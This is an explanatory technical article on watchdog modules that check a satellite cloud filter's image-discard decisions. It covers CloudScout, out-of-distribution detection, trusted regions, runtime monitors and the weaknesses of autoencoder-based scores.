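# Onboard watchdog modules: checking a detection model's discard decisions for out-of-distribution inputs

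## Why an onboard discard decision needs a second check

An onboard watchdog module is a small program on a satellite or other remote platform that checks the decisions of a larger detection model. The detection model examines each image the platform records and decides whether to keep or delete it. When it decides to delete an image, the watchdog estimates, without changing the model, whether the model has proved reliable on that kind of image. The watchdog passes doubtful cases to the mission software before the image is deleted. Earth-observation satellites are the clearest case, because they record far more than they can send to Earth.

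### More images than radio time

A satellite in low orbit can send data only while it is in view of a ground station. The amount it can send in a given period is its downlink budget. *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (Capogrosso and Magno, 2026) gives typical figures for CubeSats, which are small satellites built from ten-centimetre cubes. An S-band radio link carries at most 256 kilobits per second, a pass over a ground station lasts about ten minutes, and there are only a few passes each day. At most, one pass can therefore transmit 256,000 × 600 bits, or about 19 megabytes, and four passes can transmit about 77 megabytes.

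A typical image from Φsat-2, a European Space Agency (ESA) CubeSat, has 4,096 × 4,096 pixels in eight bands, with 12 bits per value, according to *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026). That is about 200 megabytes before compression, which would take more than ten S-band passes to send. Φsat-2 avoids this limit by sending images over a separate X-band link and using S-band for telemetry and commands, according to ESA's *Facts and figures*. Faster radios reduce the shortage but don't eliminate it. *Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (Sun, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which a satellite served by ten ground stations delivered about 30% of the data it collected. Earlier work cited in that paper put the share at 2%. The share depends heavily on the orbit, the radio and the number of stations, so neither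 figure transfers to another mission, but in both cases most of the data was not delivered.

Something has to choose what goes down, and cloud is the obvious thing to leave out.

### From image to discard

The best-documented cloud filter is CloudScout, the network that ESA flew on its Φ-Sat-1 mission. Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues (2020) describe how it works in *CloudScout*. The software feeds the network a tile of 512 × 512 pixels, about 30 kilometres on a side, in three of the camera's wavelength bands. Convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns such as edges and textures, reduce the tile to a short list of features. A final step, softmax, converts these features into probabilities for "cloudy" and "not cloudy" that add up to one. The filter discards image x when p(x) ≥ t, where p(x) is the probability of "cloudy" and t is a cut-off, and keeps it otherwise.

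The training labels contain a second threshold. The developers labelled an image cloudy when clouds covered at least 70% of it, so p(x) expresses how likely the image is to meet that threshold, not how much of it is cloudy.

From here on, "primary model" means the network, "discard call" means its decision that an image is not worth keeping, and "wrongful discard" means a discard call on data the mission would have wanted. The CloudScout team capped wrongful discards at 1.2% of all images and doubled the penalty for them during training. In ground tests, the primary model reached 92% accuracy, and wrongful discards made up about 1% of all images. It called 33.5% of the images cloudy, so roughly one discard call in 33 was wrong. The test covered all 43,092 images, including those used for training, which probably made the result look better.

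The team then tried 24 difficult images, many with salt lakes, snow or ice. The network made only four discard calls on them:

| Scene | Actual cloud cover | Probability of "cloudy" | Discard call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral Sea, clouds and ice | 35% | 99% | wrongful |
| Erie, ice and clouds | 65% | 96% | wrongful |
| Greenland, snow, ice and clouds | 85% | 99% | correct |
| Amadeus, clouds | 99% | 100% | correct |

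Four cases are too few to establish rates, but they show why the model's own confidence is a poor safeguard here. The Aral Sea and Greenland images both scored 99%, so no value of t deletes one and saves the other. The Erie image scored close to the 70% line, but the Aral Sea image scored far above it, which the developers attribute to the network mistaking the ice for a continuation of the cloud. This confusion is an old problem, and Feresin (2021), reporting on a cloud detector aboard ESA's earlier OPS-SAT satellite, called the difficulty of telling cloud from snow in ordinary colour bands obvious.

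### What Φ-Sat-1 and Φsat-2 do with cloudy images

Φ-Sat-1 launched in September 2020 on one of two shoebox-sized CubeSats. ESA's *Artificial Intelligence for Earth observation*, written before launch, describes a chip that filters out cloudy images so that only usable data come back. During initial checks, however, the satellite saved every image and logged the network's decision beside it so that people on the ground could compare the two (AIwire, 2020). In *The Φ-Sat-1 mission*, Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni (2021) write that the network's task was to identify, classify "and eventually discard" cloudy images on board. Capogrosso and Magno credit the mission with reducing downlink data by up to 30%, close to the third of images that CloudScout classified as cloudy on the ground.

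Φsat-2 followed in August 2024 and runs several applications side by side. Its cloud detector, from the Polish company KP Labs, can "detect and discard" obscured images, according to ESA's *AI for cloud detection*. Users can have its thresholds changed. The other applications also use the detector's output as input, so labelling a clear image as cloudy can cause errors in their results as well as in the selection of images to downlink.

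In practice, the Φsat-2 mission seems to have become less strict about deleting images than "discard" suggests. The team originally planned to send down mainly the results of onboard processing, but changed its mind during commissioning. ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025) announced that users would also get the underlying images, because developers need them for training. A presentation by Albani, Melega and Longepe (2026), *The ESA Φsat-2 mission*, describes the cloud application as a way to prioritise the downlink, and lists raw data among the downloads. A demonstrator can do this because it makes only about twelve acquisitions a day. A satellite that images continuously has less capacity to send down raw data, so it has more reason to delete images onboard.

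### Why deletion is unlike other errors

If the filter keeps a cloudy image, the mission wastes some radio time, and the first person to open the file finds the mistake. Based on CloudScout's ground figures, about one in ten images reaching the ground would be of this kind, and the operators could count them. If the filter wrongly discards an image, the file is gone, and the operators can't tell the mistake from a correct discard.

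Another pass over the same place does not recover a discarded observation. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that by the next ground contact the deleted observation may be unavailable and the original event no longer observable. A new image of a flooded town, for example, does not show the previous day's water level. The paper also describes a "self-blinding loop", in which a failing filter deletes the examples of its own errors that the ground team needs to diagnose and retrain it.

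The researchers measured the effect of such a failure in an offline replay with real images of a California wildfire. An image tile counted as critical if it showed at least one building with major damage or worse. A network trained on other disasters ranked 577 tiles for transmission, with room for only 58 of them. Its fixed ranking delivered 32 of the 130 critical tiles, while an idealised selector with access to the correct labels delivered 54. The researchers deliberately ordered the tiles so that the ranking got worse during the replay, so the gap measures the effect of such a failure but not how often one happens. The network also ranked tiles for sending, which is less drastic than deleting them.

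Discarding an image can lose useful data even when the model has correctly detected cloud. The CloudScout team noted that ground software can sometimes reconstruct the surface under a cloud from other dates or wavelengths, but a yes-or-no filter prevents this by deleting the whole image. Sun and colleagues' system, Stride, avoids this loss by directly transmitting images with more than 25% cloud. If Stride misclassifies an ice sheet as cloud, it wastes bandwidth but does not lose the image.

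### Unfamiliar inputs

We might expect to find wrongful discards among images unlike those the model learned from. A model's training distribution is the population that its training examples represent, which covers certain sensors, places, seasons and kinds of scene. An input unlike that population is out-of-distribution (OOD).

New missions begin with some of this mismatch. No representative set of images from the Φ-Sat-1 camera existed when the CloudScout team trained their network, so they converted 21,546 images from Sentinel-2, an older satellite, to imitate the new camera's images. Du (2025) calls the difference between training data and a new sensor's data a domain gap, which often degrades performance even though the two sets of images seem similar.

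One form of mismatch is covariate shift, in which the content is the same but looks different. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the correct answer for a given input, p(y|x), does not. The marine application on Φsat-2 is a clear example, though it is an anomaly detector and discards nothing. Szywala and colleagues trained it on simulated images to recognise normal sea and score departures from it. On a real image, it marked large areas of normal sea as anomalous, mostly as sediment, because the pixel values differed from those in training. The simulated images held reflectance values, typically between 0 and 1, whereas the real ones held sensor values of up to 4,095 that the team had divided by 4,095 but not converted to reflectance. The simulations also came from Sentinel-2 pixels 10 to 60 metres wide, while the new camera's pixels are 4.75 metres wide.

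The software itself was working, since its output in a flight-like environment differed from the ground reference in 0.04% of pixels. Comparing outputs this way can reveal errors in porting the program, but not whether the model suits its data.

In semantic shift, the content of the image is new to the network. CloudScout's developers had not trained it to recognise fog, and it gave a 1% probability of cloud for a foggy scene at Bonneville that was 87% covered according to the reference mask. The filter would have kept that image, which is the less serious mistake. New content could also lead a filter to wrongly discard an image, for instance if a network with no smoke in its training set took wildfire smoke for cloud. However, a network can still be right about unfamiliar input. Geng and colleagues distinguish a shift in the data from confirmed degradation, which takes labels or other outside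 evidence to establish.

### The watchdog's three jobs

The watchdog computes a score for each discard call. The score rises as the input looks less like those in the trusted region, the set of inputs on which tests have shown the primary model's discard calls to be reliable enough to act on. If the score exceeds a threshold, the input appears to fall outside that region, and the watchdog sends a flag to the mission system, the higher-level software in charge of storage, downlink and tasking. The mission system can then keep the image temporarily instead of deleting it.

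The primary model rated the Aral Sea image 99% cloudy, so a filter acting alone would delete it. A watchdog whose trusted region included cloud over open water but excluded sea ice should flag that decision. It would only need to detect that nobody had shown the model to be reliable on this kind of scene, without estimating how much of the white area was cloud. This example is hypothetical, since the CloudScout team did not test such a module.

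Stride includes a similar check. After an unbroken run of "cloudy" labels, it compares the new image with an older one of the same place. If the two are very similar, the white surface is probably snow or ice, because clouds move. This check covers only one known confusion, but a watchdog also has to handle confusions nobody listed in advance. Geng and colleagues observe that neither onboard filtering nor OOD detection by itself ensures that the satellite keeps images that contradict an unreliable filter. The design therefore has to both detect OOD inputs and hold those images.

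An onboard watchdog module is different from a hardware watchdog timer, which restarts a stalled computer but does not check whether its answers are right. It is also different from telemetry anomaly detection, which monitors the spacecraft's health through readings such as temperatures and voltages. Those readings can be normal even when the spacecraft deletes a good image.

### Why not simply retrain the model?

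A slow uplink is a weak reason for a second check when the detection model is small, though it is usually the first guess. Sun and colleagues put typical uplinks at tens to hundreds of kilobits per second. CloudScout occupies 2.1 megabytes, which would take less than three minutes to upload at 100 kilobits per second, and its developers kept it small so that they could replace it in flight.

The stronger reasons for a second check concern the evidence needed to retrain and retest the filter. Retraining needs labelled images from the actual sensor, including the kind the filter has been deleting. *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT* (Joukhadar, 2026) describes the standard route as sending selected images down, retraining on Earth and sending new weights up; updating a model on board is rare. Until the new weights arrive, the old model keeps deleting images. The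 new version must then be tested again. CloudScout's developers warned that converting it to the 16-bit arithmetic of its flight chip could change its behaviour unpredictably, so a good result on a workstation did not show that it would work as well on the chip.

It can be hard to tell whether a replacement model is better. In the wildfire replay, Geng and colleagues compared models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random critical tile above a random noncritical one. On the 48 tiles delivered by then, the first retrained candidate scored 0.107 lower than the old model, so the procedure rejected it. On the separate audit measure, however, the candidate scored slightly higher, at 0.651 against 0.631. After ten more tiles were delivered, a new candidate passed, with an audit score of 0.696. A team that has a qualified model with known weak spots may reasonably prefer to keep using it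 where it works and block its decisions elsewhere.

This argument supports adding a watchdog before retraining, but it doesn't justify skipping retraining. When the sensor's images differ from the training data, nearly every image is unfamiliar, and a watchdog with the same outdated definition of "normal" would flag nearly every discard decision. The Φsat-2 marine detector, which scores how far each patch is from what it has learned as normal, failed in this way, and Szywala and colleagues retrained it on real images.

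## What counts as the trusted region

A watchdog's designers have to decide what the trusted region contains before they choose how to score inputs, because a watchdog with the wrong definition of normal would fail as the Φsat-2 marine detector did. Engineers draw three boundaries around a model. The most obvious one encloses images like the training images, but it does not determine whether a deletion is safe.

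### Three boundaries around a model

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate the three boundaries, using aircraft landing as their example.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers designed the system for. For a cloud filter, it might be daylight images from one camera, over land, between 60° north and 60° south. Onboard software can check much of this from the clock and the satellite's position.

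The in-distribution domain, D_ID, contains the inputs that could have come from the same source as the training data, and all other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD).

The model scope, D_f, is the set of inputs on which a particular network f gives the right answer. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it as

D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

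where X is the set of all possible inputs and Ω(x) is the correct answer for x. A different network has a different scope, even if its training data and its mission are the same.

Dario and colleagues use these sets to define three kinds of dangerous input. The first is an image outside the ODD, such as one taken at night. The second is inside the ODD but outside D_ID, such as an image of a salt lake in a region that the training set missed. The third is inside D_ID but outside D_f, such as an ordinary half-cloudy scene that the network gets wrong.

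Only the ODD is easy to check. D_ID has no clear boundary, as Guérin and colleagues show by brightening photographs for an image classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 94% on the originals and fell to 80%, 55% and 38% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4, but none of these figures marks the point where the photographs stop being in-distribution. The model scope has a clear boundary, but finding it requires the correct answer for every image, which a satellite doesn't have.

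Researchers also disagree about which failures to call "OOD". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) applies the term even to gaps inside the region that a model covers. In its example, a traffic-sign detector for European cars can fail on a Chinese sign, which is outside its operational design domain, or on a rare European sign with too few training images. It can also fail on a sign it did not learn because developers tuned training for the best overall score. Dario and colleagues would call that last failure an in-distribution error. Adding images might fix the failure on the rare sign without fixing the one caused by tuning.

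*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead defines an input as in scope if the network's internal representation contains the features on which its output is known to rely. This test can be run without knowing the correct answer, which would be an advantage in orbit. It might still miss an error like the one on the Aral Sea image, because ice could activate the same features as cloud.

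### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each boundary and tested them on a network that finds the runway in images of a landing. The experiment doesn't discard data, but it shows how much the boundaries can differ.

The training images were synthetic views made with Google Earth Studio. Only 64% met the operational design domain (ODD), so the team removed the rest and trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that matched it too loosely. By this strict standard, the network failed on 20.2% of the test images.

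The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude fell within a permitted approach cone. The OOD monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and flagged an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training set. The model-scope monitor recorded the network's internal values for correct detections during training and flagged detections whose values fell outside those ranges.

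The team reported three metrics, each as a share of all test images. Safety gain counts errors the monitor flagged, residual hazard counts errors it missed, and availability cost counts correct results it flagged. The last column below is derived from the others.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
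| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Flagging images at random would have found an error 20% of the time. The ODD and OOD monitors did only slightly better, while the model-scope monitor did almost twice as well. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, but the evidence for this on the test set is thin. Together the monitors caught about half of the errors by flagging 41% of all images, and random flagging at that rate would have caught 41% of the errors.

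The monitors' ranking changed when the team corrupted the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The OOD monitor flagged every image, while the model-scope monitor caught fewer than 6% of the errors. One likely reason is that the model-scope monitor examines only the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses a runway. It would have the same problem with a filter that discards an image because it found no ship there.

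The OOD monitor also had weaknesses. In the heaviest fog, it flagged 95% of images although the network was still right on 71% of them. With a medium frosted blur, which the monitor's four measurements did not pick up, the network's error rate nearly doubled to 39%, but the monitor flagged only 19% of images, about the same share as in the clean set.

### Familiar images can still be misjudged

The same mismatch appears in a cloud filter. Here are four invented cases, all of them discard calls by a filter meant to delete images with at least 70% cloud:

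| | Correct discard | Wrongful discard |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Thick cloud over open sea, common in the training set | A coast under 65% cloud, which the network puts above the 70% line |
| Unfamiliar input | Thick cloud over an island chain missing from the training set | Snow taken for cloud by a network trained without snow |

A perfect OOD detector would flag the bottom row, but the mission needs flags on the right-hand column, and the two share only one cell. The snow case would change rows if the training set had included plenty of snow and the network still mistook it for cloud. The input would then be familiar, and a perfect OOD detector would allow the deletion.

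An OOD flag is therefore a proxy for error. It helps only to the extent that

P(wrongful | discard, unfamiliar) > P(wrongful | discard, familiar)

and whether that holds depends on the primary model and the kind of unfamiliarity.

Guérin and colleagues tested the proxy on laboratory benchmarks of everyday objects and house numbers. They combined 27 sets of OOD images with two network designs and used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector. When the OOD images showed objects from classes the network had never learned, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

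In those tests with new classes, every flag was correct, because a network can't correctly classify an object it has no label for. A cloud filter, however, can be right even over terrain it has never encountered, because "cloudy" is the right answer for thick cloud over any terrain. Even a perfect OOD detector can therefore flag many correct deletions.

### Cloud detectors on a new sensor

A change of camera makes every image unfamiliar to the model. *Fast-SEnSeI* (2025) explains that cloud-detection networks depend on the number, position and width of the camera's wavelength bands. The paper presents a module that accepts different combinations of bands, but only within the domain covered in training. The module therefore makes the trusted region larger but still limited.

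Du and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Multispectral Cloud Detection*, measured what happens to the cloud filter itself. They trained CloudScout's architecture and a much larger network, ResNet50, on images from Sentinel-2 and tested them on images from Landsat 9, then repeated the experiment in the other direction. They chose these satellites partly because eight of their bands closely overlap. Half of the images in each test set were cloudy by the 70% standard. The last two columns come from the counts of right and wrong answers that the team published for the three-band versions:

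| Network | Trained on → tested on | Accuracy | Images discarded | Discards that were wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudScout | Sentinel-2 → Landsat 9 | 66.4% | 18.0% | 4.4% |
| ResNet50 | Sentinel-2 → Landsat 9 | 90.8% | 44.0% | 3.6% |
| CloudScout | Landsat 9 → Sentinel-2 | 77.2% | 44.5% | 19.4% |
| ResNet50 | Landsat 9 → Sentinel-2 | 83.8% | 57.9% | 20.8% |

The CloudScout network in the top row reached 92% accuracy on Sentinel-2 images, and about 3.8% of its discards were wrong. On Landsat 9 images, its accuracy fell by 26 percentage points, but the reliability of its discards hardly changed because nearly all the new errors were cloudy images that it kept. A watchdog that detected the unfamiliar camera would have flagged every discard, and about 96% of those flags would have delayed a correct deletion.

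The eight-band versions failed in the opposite way. Between 39% and 49% of their discards were wrongful, and the CloudScout version trained on Sentinel-2 discarded 98% of the Landsat images. Flagging every discard from these versions would have been well justified. All these watchdogs would have flagged an unfamiliar camera, although the share of wrongful discards ranged from 4% to 49%.

The low figures are based on few images. The Landsat test set had 250, and the 4.4% is two wrongful discards out of 45. With counts that small, the true rate could plausibly be 13%.

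### Defining the region by wrongful discards

A trusted region for deletion should follow directly from the risk of a wrongful discard. For an image x that the primary model discards, let

r(x) = P(worth keeping | discard call, images like x)

The trusted region is then the set of inputs for which r(x) ≤ α and tests have shown that this limit holds, where α is the mission's stated limit, such as 1%. An input without this evidence stays outside the region, even if the network would have been right about it. The choice of α depends on the mission's storage and radio, and is part of setting thresholds.

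The words "images like x" are needed because an error rate applies to a group of images, not to a single deletion. Suppose 95% of a filter's discards are thick cloud over sea, and 0.5% of those are wrongful. The other 5% are snowfields, and 60% of those are wrongful. The overall error rate is 3.5%, so a mission with a 5% limit could trust all the discards even though most of the snow discards were mistakes. The limit therefore has to hold separately for each kind of scene that the watchdog can tell apart.

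A trusted region based on overall accuracy would have a different shape. If the filter correctly keeps 950 of 1,000 snowy mountain images and discards the other 50, 30 of them wrongly, its accuracy is 97%, but most of the images it discards are good data. In Du and colleagues' results, the top row of the table has the lowest overall accuracy but nearly the highest share of correct discards.

Retraining can also increase wrongful discards even as it improves accuracy. When Du and colleagues updated a quarter of that CloudScout network's weights using labelled Landsat images, accuracy rose from 66% to 90%, but wrongful discards rose from 2 to 18 of the 250 test images, or 13% of everything the updated network discarded. A mission with a 5% limit on wrongful discards would have had to reject the update, or at least narrow the trusted region. The same method worked far better on the eight-band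 version, where the share of wrongful discards fell from 49% to 3%.

Capping wrongful discards as a share of all images, such as the 1.2% cap the CloudScout developers used, doesn't solve the problem either. On Landsat images, the original CloudScout network stays under that cap at 0.8% and ResNet50 exceeds it at 1.6%, although ResNet50's discards were at least as reliable. CloudScout stays under the cap because it discards less than half as many images as ResNet50.

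The amount of cloud in the region also affects r(x). ResNet50, trained on Landsat and tested on Sentinel-2, discarded 92% of the cloudy images and 24% of the clear ones. If those two rates stayed fixed and 80% of images were cloudy, as in a rainy season, about 6% of its discards would be wrongful. In a dry season with 20% cloudy images, the share would be 51%. A half-cloudy test set would give the wrong figure for both seasons, so the evidence for a trusted region should come from images with about as much cloud as the satellite will encounter in operation.

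All of this assumes that the mission has decided what is worth keeping. Under the 70% standard, a tile with 75% cloud is a correct discard, but if it measures 30 kilometres on a side, it still shows 225 square kilometres of clear ground. Furutanpey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks*, call these clear areas "clear slivers". They applied cut-offs of 70% and 50% cloud to the output of their own cloud detector and found that such rules delete more than a fifth of all clear pixels in expert-labelled images. Most of that loss came from frames that the detector wrongly placed above the cut-off, which a watchdog could in principle flag. But even a perfect detector would discard the slivers, and a watchdog built on the 70% label would treat their deletion as trusted. A mission that wants to keep them has to change its definition of a wrongful discard.

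The examples used to define the region should be chosen with the same care. Networks make mistakes even on their training data, and Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should not learn those mistakes as normal. When they removed misclassified training images before fitting one simple monitor, it caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with little change in the share of its flags that were correct. The gain is small, but it takes almost no extra work. The equivalent for a watchdog is to build the region only from discards that people have confirmed as correct.

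### The case for checking only discard calls

A watchdog of this kind runs only when the primary model decides to discard an image, because a wrongly discarded image can't be recovered. This also saves computing. CloudScout, for example, classified only about a third of its ground-test images as cloudy.

Keeping cloudy images by mistake can still lose data indirectly. After the move to Landsat, 40% of the images that the three-band CloudScout network kept were cloudy, up from about 11% on its original sensor. Suppose the radio can send 40 of every 100 images captured, and the satellite picks them at random from those the filter kept. About 16 would be cloudy. A perfect filter would have kept 50 clear images, enough to fill all 40 places. The clear images left behind wait in storage, and if storage fills up, the satellite may have to delete them.

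If the filter began to keep every image, it would make no discard decisions, so the watchdog would raise no flags even as cloudy images filled the downlink. The operators, however, could count the cloudy images as they arrived, then adjust or retrain the filter. They cannot see the images that the satellite deletes, which is the main reason for a small watchdog to concentrate on discards.

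## Scoring the input without looking inside the model

The easiest watchdog to add to an existing satellite uses only the image, the data recorded with it and the primary model's discard decision. It doesn't need the network's internal values, so it works even when a supplier delivers the primary model as a sealed program. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes how to learn such a monitor from observations made from outside the model.

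This kind of watchdog gives an image the same score whichever model discarded it. The score depends on a particular model only through the examples that define the trusted region, which are ideally discards that people have confirmed as correct. If the mission replaces the primary model, it can keep the watchdog's program, but people have to confirm a new set of discards.

### Range checks

The checks that need the least computation barely use the image. Joukhadar and colleagues list lighting, viewing angle, atmosphere and sensor effects among the conditions that drift during a mission, and a satellite can track several of these from its clock, position and instrument readings. The time and position determine the season and the sun's height, which affects brightness and shadows. Sensor temperature matters because a warmer detector usually produces more noise.

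The watchdog compares each value with the range that the confirmed discards cover. If quantity j ran from l_j to u_j in those images and has the value m_j in the new one, a simple score is

s = the largest of 0, (l_j − m_j)/(u_j − l_j) and (m_j − u_j)/(u_j − l_j), over all j

The score is zero when every value is within its range. Otherwise, it is the furthest any value falls outside its range, measured as a fraction of that range's width. For example, if the sun was between 25° and 65° above the horizon in the confirmed discards, an image taken with the sun at 15° would score 10/40, or 0.25.

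Checking latitude and month separately misses unfamiliar combinations of the two. If the examples cover 30° north in every month but 60° north only in July, a snowy scene at 60° north in January passes both checks. The watchdog could instead store a count of confirmed discards for each region and month. Squares of 10° by 10° give 648 regions and 7,776 counts, which take up only a few kilobytes. The counts would be hard to fill, because even CloudScout's 21,546 converted training images would average fewer than three per count. Larger regions hold more examples, but they mix salt lakes with the ordinary land around them.

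In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) built range checks for a drone whose network looks for people on a landing pad. They limited the network to altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera tilts within 10° and a mapped area of an airfield. Each limit reflects an effect on the image, since people cover fewer pixels from higher up, speed can blur them, and trees and cars appear beyond the airfield. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres, so it could be operating normally while its network was outside its limits. The same can happen on a satellite that is working normally when the sun is lower than in any training image.

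### Simple image statistics

The drone monitor also measured brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, the four properties that Dario and colleagues used for their runway images. They set the limits by fitting a curve to the training values of each property, and give 1% as an example cut-off. Cutting off 1% at both ends of all four curves would flag at most about 8% of images like those in training, but their monitor flagged 19% of the clean test images. The test set included approach positions that the team had removed from training, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely cause is that the training runways did not cover the variety of those in the test. A satellite watchdog fitted to too few places would raise false alarms for the same reason.

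For a cloud filter, the more serious problem is that snow and cloud can both be bright and smooth in visible light. Shortwave infrared helps distinguish them because snow is much darker than most clouds at those wavelengths. A watchdog can therefore benefit from using bands that the primary model doesn't use, if the camera has them.

*Cloud Filtering and Novelty Detection using Onboard Machine Learning*, by Wagstaff, Altinok and colleagues, reports tests of two cloud detectors on NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite between November 2016 and March 2017. The detector that used only visible bands produced 19 usable results and misclassified snow or bright surface deposits as cloud in two scenes. The other detector used one blue and two infrared bands and made no such errors, but it ran only seven times, and the paper doesn't say whether any of those scenes contained snow.

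### Checking a discard against the weather

An image can also be compared with weather records for its time and place. Joukhadar and colleagues did this on the ground to label images for the cloud detector on SpIRIT, a small Australian satellite, without downloading the images. For each image, they looked up cloud cover at 36 points in a square extending one degree in every direction from its centre, then calculated the average and standard deviation. They labelled an image cloudy if the average exceeded 20%, but accepted the label automatically only if the standard deviation was below 20 percentage points. In one example, the average was 99.75% and the standard deviation 0.76 points, so the label was accepted automatically. In another, the figures were 42.67% and 35.39 points, so a person checked a small preview image.

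A watchdog could store an uploaded weather forecast and give a high score to any image discarded as "cloudy" when the forecast was for clear sky. The SpIRIT team didn't try this, and a forecast would be less accurate than the after-the-fact weather records they used. The check would also be least reliable under broken cloud. The Aral Sea image that CloudScout wrongly discarded was 35% cloudy, so it could easily have been one of the cases that couldn't be settled from the weather data.

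### How an autoencoder scores an image

Range checks reduce an image to a few numbers chosen by engineers. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns its own summary. To use one as a watchdog, engineers would train it on confirmed discards in three steps:

1. The encoder f compresses an image x into a short code, z = f(x). A CloudScout tile has 512 × 512 × 3, or 786,432, values, and the code might have a hundred.
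2. The decoder g tries to rebuild the image from the code, giving x̂ = g(z).
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂, added up over all pixels.

In orbit, the network no longer changes. The watchdog compresses and rebuilds each discarded image, and the score is the remaining error:

s(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The watchdog flags an input if s(x) exceeds a threshold. The idea is that a short code can store only patterns that recur in the training images, so the network should reconstruct an unfamiliar image badly.

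The error is a distance, and it has no fixed relation to the chance that an image is unfamiliar. An image with an error of 8 isn't necessarily twice as likely to be unfamiliar as one with an error of 4. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, warns against treating the error as a calibrated probability of abnormality.

### Bui and Marks's neural network watchdog

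An earlier paper, *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers* (Bui and Marks, 2020), uses the word "watchdog" for this arrangement. Its motivating example is a network trained to tell kittens from puppies, which will label a picture of a kumquat as one or the other. Bui and Marks screened the classifier's inputs with a separate autoencoder, without changing the classifier or inspecting its workings.

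The classifier's task was to recognise handwritten digits. Bui and Marks trained both networks on 50,000 digit images from MNIST, a standard collection, and used another 10,000 to check the training. They then gave the autoencoder 10,000 new digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing in the same format, 28 × 28 greyscale pixels with values from 0 to 1.

Bui and Marks measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences, so the largest possible value is √784, or 28. The average was about 2.4 for digits and 7.9 for clothing, which is a typical difference per pixel of about 0.09 and 0.28. The averages don't show how far the two groups overlap. Bui and Marks plotted detections against false alarms for a range of thresholds and left the choice of threshold to the user.

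Telling digits from clothing is an easy test. A digit is a thin stroke on a black background, while a shirt fills much of the frame, so even a brightness check would probably separate many of them. Letters would have been harder to tell from digits, because they are made of similar strokes, and telling ice from cloud is closer to that problem. Every flag on a clothing image was also certain to prevent an error, as in Guérin and colleagues' tests with new classes, but a flag on a cloud filter's input may not prevent one.

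Bui and Marks acknowledged that an image with a low error may not belong to the familiar kind. Later work found that relying on low error to identify familiar images can fail badly.

### Unfamiliar images with a low error

A small made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose an autoencoder processes one pixel at a time, in two wavelength bands, and was trained only on cloud pixels with nearly equal brightness in both bands, between 0.6 and 0.9. The best one-number code is the average of the two brightness values, and the decoder outputs that average for both bands.

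| Pixel | Brightness in the two bands | Reconstruction | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.0002 |
| Sand | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Dark water | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0 |

The sand correctly gets a high score. The dark water is nothing like the training pixels, but it gets the lowest score in the table because its two bands are also equal. The autoencoder has learned the relation between the bands but not the range of values over which it held.

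*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply and add, can perfectly rebuild an input far from any training example. The network projects each input onto a flat surface through the training data, so any point already on that surface comes back unchanged. Practical networks are nonlinear, but many use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Far from the training data, the pattern of zeros can stop changing, and the network then behaves like a linear one.

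Bouman and Heskes also found the failure in a convolutional autoencoder for images. They trained it on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with codes of only two numbers so that they could search the whole plane of codes for points with low error. They decoded one such point into an image that shared features with the digits but didn't look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. A second network, trained on 0 and 1, rebuilt a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 for its training images. Any threshold low enough to flag these images would also flag every training image.

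Bouman and Heskes constructed these images deliberately, so the results show that blind spots exist but not how often a camera would photograph one. The blind spots varied with the choice of digits and with the random numbers used to start training, and some vanished after one round of training and reappeared after the next. Finding no blind spots in one trained copy is therefore weak evidence that another has none, and engineers who retrain a watchdog need to repeat the search on the new version. Bouman and Heskes recommend such a search before use and, for codes too long to map, suggest using an optimiser to find decoded images with a low error.

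They are sceptical of several proposed repairs. One adds a memory of typical training patterns to the network. This can limit the problem, but it makes the network harder to train and much worse at rebuilding images.

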